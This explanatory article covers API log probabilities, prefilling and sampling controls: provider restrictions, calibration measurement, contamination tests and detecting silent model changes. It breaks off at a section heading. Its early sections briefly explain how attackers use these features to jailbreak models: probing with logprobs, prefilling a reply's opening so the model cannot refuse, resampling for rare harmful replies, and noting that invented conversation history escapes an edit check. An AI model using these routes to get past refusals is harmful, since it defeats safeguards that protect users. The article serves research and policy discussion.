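# Log probabilities, prefilling and sampling controls in AI model APIs: research value against jailbreak risk

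## What the three features do and who can still use them

Large language models are programs that continue text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text and settings to the server, which returns the model's reply. The company decides which settings a request may contain and which numbers the server returns with the reply.

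Three such features are in dispute. Log probabilities show how likely the model rated each piece of text it wrote. Prefilling lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Sampling controls set how random the choice of each word is. People use all three to measure and audit models, and also to get help that developers trained the models to refuse. The three companies have closed most of these features on their newest models. People disagree about how much harm the closures prevent, what research they end, and whether companies could keep the features open for people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

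### From scores to a word

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write a reply it repeats a single step. It takes all the text so far, the customer's and its own, and computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier continuation. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

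pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The third token is then drawn about once in 63 times instead of once in 11. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the probabilities more even, at 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, so a setting of 0 conventionally means always choosing the token with the highest logit.

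Besides temperature, the main sampling controls are top-k and top-p, which exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. Google describes a server that applies top-k first, then top-p, and then draws from the remaining tokens using the temperature. In the three-token example above, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens (0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910) and rescales them to 0.731 and 0.269. The third token, which had a 9% chance, can no longer appear, however many times the customer repeats the request.

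A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at its place in the output. At temperature 1, the three tokens have log probabilities of −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. These are as far apart as the logits were, so anyone who can read the log probabilities knows the logits up to an added constant. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. An API that returns log probabilities gives them for the token it drew and, on request, for the few most likely alternatives. The list of alternatives is usually called top-k log probabilities, where k is the number of alternatives reported. This k is unrelated to the top-k sampling setting.

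Logit bias is a related control that acts before the draw. The customer specifies a token and an amount, and the server adds that amount to the token's logit. Adding 2 to the third token's logit in the example makes the logits 2, 1 and 2, and raises its probability from 0.090 to 0.422, equal to the first token's. A token with a large negative bias is practically never drawn.

### Writing the model's side of the conversation

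A chat API represents a conversation as a list of messages, each with the role "user" for the customer's side or "assistant" for the model's. Normally the list ends with a user message and the model writes the whole reply. Anthropic's API reference defines prefilling as ending the list with an assistant message instead, so that the reply continues from where that message stops. For example, a developer who wants a one-word verdict on a product review can write "The sentiment of this review is" as the final assistant message and have the model generate the next token.

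The server skips sampling for the prefilled tokens and computes the logits for whatever comes after them. The model continues the customer's words as it would continue its own, though it may still detect the difference. An article that O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reprinted from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum* mentions research in which models could detect that someone had prefilled their response. The same article notes that if only the second half of an answer is wrong, a developer can prefill the first half and regenerate the rest.

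Prefilling is easy to confuse with fabricated history, in which the customer writes complete earlier replies and presents them to the model as its own. With fabricated history, the last message is still the user's, so the model begins its new reply itself and has a chance to refuse, which a prefilled opening can take away. Anthropic's *Messages examples* allows earlier assistant turns that did not come from Claude, Anthropic's model, and explains that this is possible because the API is stateless, meaning that the customer sends the full conversation with every request.

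Customers can still fabricate conversation history when prefilling is unavailable. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes the closest thing to a restriction on this. Claude Opus 5.5 attaches "thinking blocks", records of its intermediate reasoning, to its replies, and customers send these back as the conversation continues. By default, the API rejects a request from a recently opened account if the customer has changed anything earlier in the conversation since the model produced a block. This catches edits to a real conversation, but the check as Anthropic describes it would not catch a history that the customer invents from scratch, because that history contains no thinking blocks.

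### Why the same features serve attackers

A jailbreak is an input or a use of the API that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attack surface is the set of inputs, settings and outputs an attacker can use to do this. All three features enlarge the attack surface, for much the same reasons they are useful in research.

Researchers use log probabilities to see how confident the model was. Attackers can use them to see whether rewording a request has moved the model slightly closer to complying, even while every visible reply is still a refusal. Prefilling lets a researcher put a model in an exact situation and see what it does next, but it also lets an attacker write the start of the reply, where the model would otherwise have refused. Sampling controls help researchers repeat an experiment or bring out rare behaviour, which also helps an attacker who needs only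 one bad reply in a thousand.

Security researchers classify access by how much of a system a tester can see. Black-box access shows only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, and log probabilities are the standard example. White-box access shows the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the activations (the intermediate values it computes while running). This scale fits log probabilities well but fits prefilling and sampling controls badly, because those two features let a tester steer the model and reveal nothing by themselves. A tester with only black-box access can still have a lot of control over the model.

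These limits don't apply to users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They run the softmax on their own machines, can read every log probability, and can begin the reply with any words they like. The article that O'Reilly reprinted emphasizes this access and argues that the features are inherent in how language models work and cost almost nothing to provide, so withholding them is a policy choice.

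The author concedes part of the case for closing off these features. Log probabilities speed up distillation, the copying of one model by training another on its outputs. Prefilling arguably gives attackers another way in, and the article cites a study that found prefilling attacks very effective against leading open-weight models. The author replies that companies already screen requests with safety classifiers, separate models that look for harmful content, and could screen prefilled text the same way. That is plausible, but the author doesn't test it.

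### What the newest models accept

Accounts of OpenAI's rules contradict each other. According to the O'Reilly article, OpenAI no longer returns log probabilities for GPT-5 models. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, likewise lists temperature, top-p, log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models, including the GPT-5 series. Reasoning models work through intermediate reasoning before they answer.

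In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported testing GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned log probabilities when the request asked for them in the right field, even with the temperature set to 0. Another developer in the thread said that the original GPT-5 models return an error for the same request, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

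The explanation is a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate reasoning the model does. At "none", the model answers without any. Microsoft's notes list "none" as an option for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the lowest setting for the original GPT-5 is "minimal". The developer who opened the thread had set the effort to "none". So the claim in O'Reilly is correct for the original GPT-5 series but too broad for its successors, which can return log probabilities with reasoning switched off.

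Access was patchy even there. In the survey, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error on requests for even two. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. One developer also suspected that the API might be accepting the temperature setting and then ignoring it. Nobody in the thread settled this. Doing so would require comparing the spread of replies at different temperatures, because a request could succeed even if the setting were ignored.

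OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and the log probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so these features are unavailable on both. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms that Astra's range starts at "low". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have a "none" setting, and the rule allows the features when it is selected. Researchers can therefore have grey-box access to these three less capable models with reasoning turned off, but only black-box access to Astra, the model whose behaviour probably matters most.

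OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in the guide. There is at least a statistical complication. Write q for the question, r for one particular run of reasoning and a for the answer. With reasoning on, the server could report p(a | q, r), the probability of the answer given the reasoning that the model happened to draw. A researcher usually wants p(a | q), which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have drawn:

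p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

A single log probability covers one term of that sum, so it would be harder to interpret but still informative. This complication doesn't explain why the temperature control is also removed.

Anthropic has never offered log probabilities, according to the account in O'Reilly. It offered prefilling but later withdrew it. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reject a prefilled reply with a 400 error, the code for an invalid request. Claude Sonnet 5 returns the same error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and the first full version of Anthropic's Python library drops the three parameters from its message functions. For the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic lists further restrictions and does not mention restoring prefilling or sampling controls.

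Anthropic's *Release notes* say that text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, but that text from Sonnet 4.6, an older model, may lack it when a request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. This implies that Sonnet 4.6 still accepts such values. Preserving the watermark may also be a motive for locking these settings, separate from preventing jailbreaks, although Anthropic does not give it as one.

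Google has restricted its newest models about as much. In its migration guide, it tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to delete temperature, top-p, top-k, the penalties on repeated words, any request for more than one candidate reply, and prefilled "model" turns ("model" is Google's name for the assistant role). Google's stated reason, given for the Gemini 3 models, is that the model manages its own sampling for best results. It advises developers who want repeatable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that precedes a conversation. This is a weak substitute because an instruction can change the probabilities, but the server still draws from them at random.

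Two slightly older models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore custom values for the three sampling controls, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Ignoring the values is worse for research than returning an error, because an experimenter who sets the temperature to 0 gets a full set of results drawn at some other temperature. In a blog post about the change, Schmalbach, a software developer, warns other developers that a request can still be valid even though it no longer gives them the control they expected.

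| Models | Log probabilities | Prefilling | Sampling controls | Date of the company's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | No | Not stated | No temperature or top-p | 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Not stated | Temperature and top-p, only with reasoning effort "none" | 25 November 2026 |
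| Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | None documented | No: error | Not stated | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | None documented | Not stated | Default values only; others cause an error | 30 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | None documented | No change listed from Opus 5 | No change listed from Opus 5 | 7 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon (Google) | Not stated | No | No | 3 December 2026 |
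| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Not stated | Not stated | Ignored if set | 21 July 2026 |

Some important gaps in the table concern Google's log probabilities and OpenAI's prefilling and logit bias. According to the O'Reilly article, Google returns the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Gemini 4 may well still support log probabilities, since Google's list of settings to delete for that model does not mention them, but that omission is weak evidence. It is unclear whether OpenAI still allows prefilling. Its old Completions endpoint continued whatever text it was given, so a developer could write the start of an answer, but GPT-6 Astra does not support that endpoint. Logit bias is the least certain. Microsoft says the reasoning models before GPT-6 do not support it, but OpenAI's list of settings to remove for GPT-6 does not include it.

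## Measuring calibration with and without log probabilities

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. People know which answers to check if a model is less confident about the 10% it gets wrong, but not if it is equally confident about everything.

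Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was right. Log probabilities supply the score directly. Without them, a researcher has to prompt the model for a confidence estimate, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

Outsiders have to measure calibration themselves because developers mostly don't publish results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

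### Expected calibration error

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. This is how it works for an invented model that has answered 100 questions:

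| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 100 | 0.81 | 73 | 0.73 | | ECE = 0.100 |

Three quarters of the error comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident.

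ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and it can be perfect even when the confidence score is useless. If this model reported a confidence of 0.73 for every answer, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use the score to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence and ties count as half, the model in the table has an AUROC of 0.60. With a constant confidence of 0.73, it would be 0.50. Unlike ECE, AUROC does not measure whether the confidence values are too high or too low.

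### What the probabilities showed

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four of Anthropic's own models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token, and read the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated over a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

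Open-ended questions have no answer letters to compare, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and read the probability of "True". This probability was well calibrated when the prompt included examples, but without them it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. They also trained models to predict in advance whether they would know an answer. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions like those in its training, but only 0.606 on a word-completion test. This last experiment involved changing the model, so an outsider could not have run it through an ordinary API, with or without log probabilities.

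Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 fixed most of the problem on three tests. With two options at 0.99 and 0.01, for example, that temperature lowers the first to about 0.86. A researcher who has the log probabilities can make this correction without running the model again.

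OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found the same kind of damage in a much larger model. It compared GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions with its accuracy, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but post-training made its calibration considerably worse. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

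Later studies suggest that the damage to calibration depends on the post-training method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open-weight model Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between replies was not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that imitation training can restore calibration degraded by reinforcement learning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead used a separate model, the small open-weight Gemma-3-12B, to reduce GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

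### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest substitute for a log probability is to have the model write down its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2. They used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In the simplest version, the model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. GPT-4's calibration errors were:

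| Source of GPT-4's confidence score | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on SciQ | ECE on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 sampled answers that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in every column, and asking for four guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets. The companies didn't provide log probabilities for several of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10 samples per question. For the Claude models they kept the default top-p of 0.7, which distorts the estimate further. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.72, a top-p of 0.7 removes every alternative, and all 10 samples give that answer. Even so, other researchers often cite the paper as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated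 than log probabilities, and a caption in the paper describes the comparison that way.

Kim and Kang (2026) made the comparison with real token probabilities in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five open-weight models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its probability. When the answer followed the bare question, the token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the AUROC rose to 0.757. This change of context reversed which method was better by AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and which was better by ECE in 8 as well.

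The model's log probability for an answer depends on a prompt that the researcher chooses. In this experiment, the average token score went from 0.149 to 0.732 between the two prompts. Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence was worse calibrated on average (an ECE of 0.433) than the token probabilities in either context (about 0.31). This may be partly because their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, apart from a few larger ones they used as a check. Tian and colleagues likewise found that asking for confidence helped less consistently on Llama 2 than on the GPT and Claude models.

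Anyone can still calculate the calibration of a closed model's stated confidence, since this takes only the model's text and an answer key. But without log probabilities, they lose a way to diagnose a bad result, and different causes need different fixes. If a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, its probabilities may be equally overconfident, or they may be reasonable but badly reported in its text.

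Log probabilities can also make stated confidence more precise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The researcher reads the probability of each digit and uses these probabilities to compute a weighted average, counting each digit d as d/10 + 0.05. If a model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79. Someone who sees only the text will get "9" most of the time and conclude that the model is 95% sure.

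### The price of repeated sampling

The other substitute is to ask the same question n times and use the share of replies that give a particular answer. If the true probability is p, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, a standard error of 0.02 requires 0.25 / 0.02² = 625 samples. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would therefore take 625,000 requests, whereas an API with log probabilities could return the numbers being estimated in 1,000. Rare answers take far more samples. For a relative error of 10%, the number of samples is (1 − p) / (0.01 × p), which is about a million at p = 0.0001. With that many samples, the researcher expects to see the answer 100 times, give or take 10. An API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens may also omit such a rare token, so log probabilities help here only when the server reports that token.

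Researchers rarely draw 625 samples, and drawing too few inflates the calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of exactly 0.5 on thousands of questions, and "yes" is correct on half of them. With 10 samples per question, the share of "yes" answers will by chance be 0.3 on some questions and 0.7 on others, but "yes" will still be correct on half the questions in each group. If each possible share has its own bin, the measured ECE would be about 0.12, compared with about 0.016 for 625 samples.

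This matters for the results of Tian and colleagues, whose baseline used 10 samples. Some of the baseline's error could be noise, especially on TriviaQA, where GPT-4's error was only 0.078. But noise probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because they saw no meaningful improvement when they repeated the measurement for GPT-3.5 with 20 samples. Questions on which the model nearly always gives the same answer also produce much less noise than the 50:50 case.

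Customers also can no longer set the temperature on many of the newest models, so the share of samples that give a particular answer describes the model only at the temperature the company has fixed.

Free-form answers add another difficulty, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France 10 times and replies "Paris" 5 times, "It is Paris" 3 times and "Lyon" twice. A common measure of how spread out the replies are is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each distinct reply. Counting these as three different replies gives an entropy of 1.03. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed, first groups replies that mean the same thing. The two groups here have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. The lower figure better describes how unsure the model is about the capital.

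Counting replies in each group needs no log probabilities, so the method works on closed models. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the method takes extra computation, because all the replies have to be generated and sorted by meaning. The method also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0.

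Sampling has one advantage over log probabilities. The log probability of "Paris" covers only that wording, whereas the share of sampled answers that mean "Paris" estimates how likely the model is to give that answer in any wording.

### When the reasoning comes first

Log probabilities are less useful for measuring calibration in reasoning models, because the reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, and the answer's tokens simply follow from that reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme case in models that take images and text. The first answer had an informative log probability, but when the model reasoned and answered again with its earlier answer still in view, the log probability went almost to 0, a probability of nearly 1. The paper argues that ordinary reasoning has the same effect on the final answer to a lesser degree.

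*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found a similar pattern in plain text. Models were more confident when they reasoned before choosing an option, and their confidence rose more when the choice was wrong. Calibration got worse for most of the models.

Suppose that a model's reasoning leads to answer A in 60% of runs and to B in the other 40%, and that the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it reached. The log probability from a single run indicates 99% confidence, but the probability that the model answers A, averaged over all its possible reasoning, is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. Researchers can estimate this average only by running the model repeatedly. If they had the log probability for every run, averaging A's probability across runs instead of counting how often the model answers A would need only about 4% fewer runs for the same precision.

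In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and it became more accurate as the reasoning went on. This is compatible with their token probabilities being worse calibrated. When a model has tried several approaches and backtracked, its reasoning contains evidence about how hard the question was. Its stated confidence can reflect that evidence even though its final token has a probability close to 1.

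Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, then asked how much repeated sampling adds. They ran three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, agreement between samples, and an equal mix of the two. They measured ranking only, because stated confidence often runs on the wrong scale. The average AUROC values, multiplied by 100, were:

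| Confidence score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement between samples | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Equal mix | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Equal mix | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Two samples, each with a stated confidence, did better than eight samples with either method alone. The combined method needs only text, so researchers can use it on closed models. Two runs per question may be enough to pick out unreliable answers. The 625 samples are needed only to estimate one probability accurately.

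Del and colleagues didn't include log probabilities in the comparison, so their results don't show what these would have added. The most promising place to look for a benefit is the reasoning rather than the final answer. The DeepConf method scores each run by the probabilities of its reasoning tokens and discards the less confident runs. It reportedly improves large models' results on competition mathematics. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) questions what the score measures, because shorter chains of reasoning are more often correct, so a score that tracks length can appear to track correctness. Researchers can separate the two only on models that provide log probabilities for reasoning tokens.

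### Scoring text that the model did not write

The substitutes so far all apply to the model's own answers. Some measurements instead require the probability the model assigns to a text that someone else supplies, and sampling is impractical for these. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million, so even a sentence made of likely tokens will almost never appear in the samples.

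Many benchmarks score each candidate answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, given the question. They count the answer with the highest total as the model's choice, rather than asking the model to choose. Log probabilities are negative, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. Testers often use the average per token instead, which can change the result. For example, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.3 has a higher total probability than a three-token answer with 0.6 per token (0.3 against 0.216), but a lower average (0.3 against 0.6).

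This kind of scoring matters most for models without post-training, which may not follow an instruction to pick a letter. It also avoids marking a model down for answering in an unexpected format.

Chat APIs were a poor fit for scoring candidate answers by likelihood even when they returned log probabilities, because they return them only for tokens the model generates, not for those in the request. CAPPr is a Python tool that classifies text by the likelihood of each candidate label. Of OpenAI's models, it supports only some of those on the older Completions endpoint. A slow workaround would require a chat API with both prefilling and log probabilities. The tester could prefill the candidate answer one token at a time and look for the next token among the reported alternatives.

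On a closed model, a tester can ask for a letter and check the reply, but the resulting scores aren't interchangeable with scores based on likelihood. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* cites work by Parupudi showing that model rankings on multiple-choice leaderboards change with the test set-up, and that a small number of questions accounts for most of the gaps between models. A difference in score between a closed model tested by letters and an open-weight model tested by likelihood could therefore come from the scoring method.

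Likelihoods can also be used to test for contamination, meaning that benchmark questions were in the model's training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that relies on the order of questions in most benchmarks being arbitrary. A model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, whereas a model that has memorised the file will.

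Their test splits the benchmark into consecutive blocks. For each block i, it computes

sᵢ = log p(questions in the published order) − average of log p(questions in shuffled order)

It then uses a t-test to check whether the average of the sᵢ is above 0. The t-test controls the false-alarm rate, which matters if the result is to support an accusation against a developer.

Oren and colleagues tried the test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia text mixed with 10 test sets, some repeated up to 100 times. With 50 blocks and 51 shuffles, the test detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. For one of the seven, the probability of so strong a result by chance was about 2 in 100 billion. Further trials put the threshold for detection at around four copies. They found little sign of contamination when they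 tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which they consider borderline given how many tests they ran.

The test can't detect questions that entered the training data in reworded form, and it fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. The title calls the test "black box" because it needs no weights or training data, but it does need log probabilities for supplied text, which makes it grey-box. If a closed model doesn't provide these, researchers can only prompt it with part of a benchmark and check whether it recites the rest. Oren and colleagues note that such methods need strong memorisation and have no guaranteed false-alarm rate. A model that refuses to recite may still have seen the benchmark in training, since its developer could have trained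 it not to reproduce texts.

### Closed and open-weight models compared

The log probabilities that OpenAI's less capable GPT-6 models return with reasoning switched off are enough to repeat the lettered multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues. For closed models that return none, the position is as follows:

| Question | Closed model without log probabilities | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
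| Does stated confidence match accuracy? | Yes, from the text alone | Yes |
| Which answers are likely to be wrong? | Yes, with stated confidence and a few samples | Yes |
| How probable is a common answer? | Yes, with hundreds of samples per question | Yes, usually from one run if the model doesn't reason first |
| How probable is a rare or supplied answer? | Rarely practical | Yes |
| Did post-training harm calibration? | Only if the company also offers the earlier version | Yes, if the developer released both versions |
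| Did the training data include this benchmark, word for word? | Only by seeing whether the model can recite it | Yes, by a statistical test, if the model saw several copies |

Researchers don't necessarily need their own hardware to use open-weight models. DeepInfra, a company that hosts them, returns log probabilities with up to 20 alternatives per token. Researchers may still have to run the model themselves to score text they supply.

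Open-weight models are good for developing and checking a method, but they can't replace a closed model in a study of that model. The three versions of Mistral-7B shared the same original weights, and post-training alone made one of them badly calibrated. Outsiders can't inspect the post-training of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so a good result on an open-weight model is weak evidence about either.

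## Detecting unannounced changes to a model behind an API

A calibration score, like any published test result, describes the model as served on the day of the test. The provider can later change the model without changing its name. To save money, it can quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision) or send some requests to a cheaper model. It can also train the model further or add a hidden system instruction. Published evaluations and customers' own tests then go out of date without warning.

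Some changes are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

To detect a change, an auditor needs something to compare the service with. For an open-weight model, that can be the published weights, run on the auditor's own machine. For a closed model bought through a reseller, it can be the developer's official API. An auditor who suspects the developer of changing a closed model can only compare the API with its earlier behaviour.

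### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of replies, one from the reference and one from the API. Their standard test has 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. The auditor draws an average of 10 replies per prompt from each side, up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. The similarity k of two replies to the same prompt depends on how many positions have the same token in both. The test then computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

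MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the reference, y and y′ are replies from the API, and E is the average. Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 40% of positions on average, and two replies from different sources agree at 34%. The distance is then 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sources many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large.

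In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It always detected a swap between two different models, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. Each audit cost less than $1. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Every Together AI endpoint passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

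An endpoint can be flagged for different outputs even if its weights haven't changed. Perplexity's replies seemed less varied than the reference model's, which a lower temperature could also cause. *AgentProv* (2026) examined nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. At five, the provider counted more prompt tokens than the auditor had sent, a sign of a hidden system instruction. Model equality testing flagged all five, so auditors who use it may mistake an added instruction for a swapped model.

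A provider can also hide a swap by diluting it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed replies from a Llama model with replies from its quantized version. When 20% of the replies came from the quantized version, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. They tried other text-based checks too:

- Classifiers trained on 10,000 replies from each version were right about 50% of the time at telling a model from its quantized copy, which is chance. Earlier work had reached about 98% for telling different models apart.
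- Asking the model about its own size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.
- Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

### What log probabilities add

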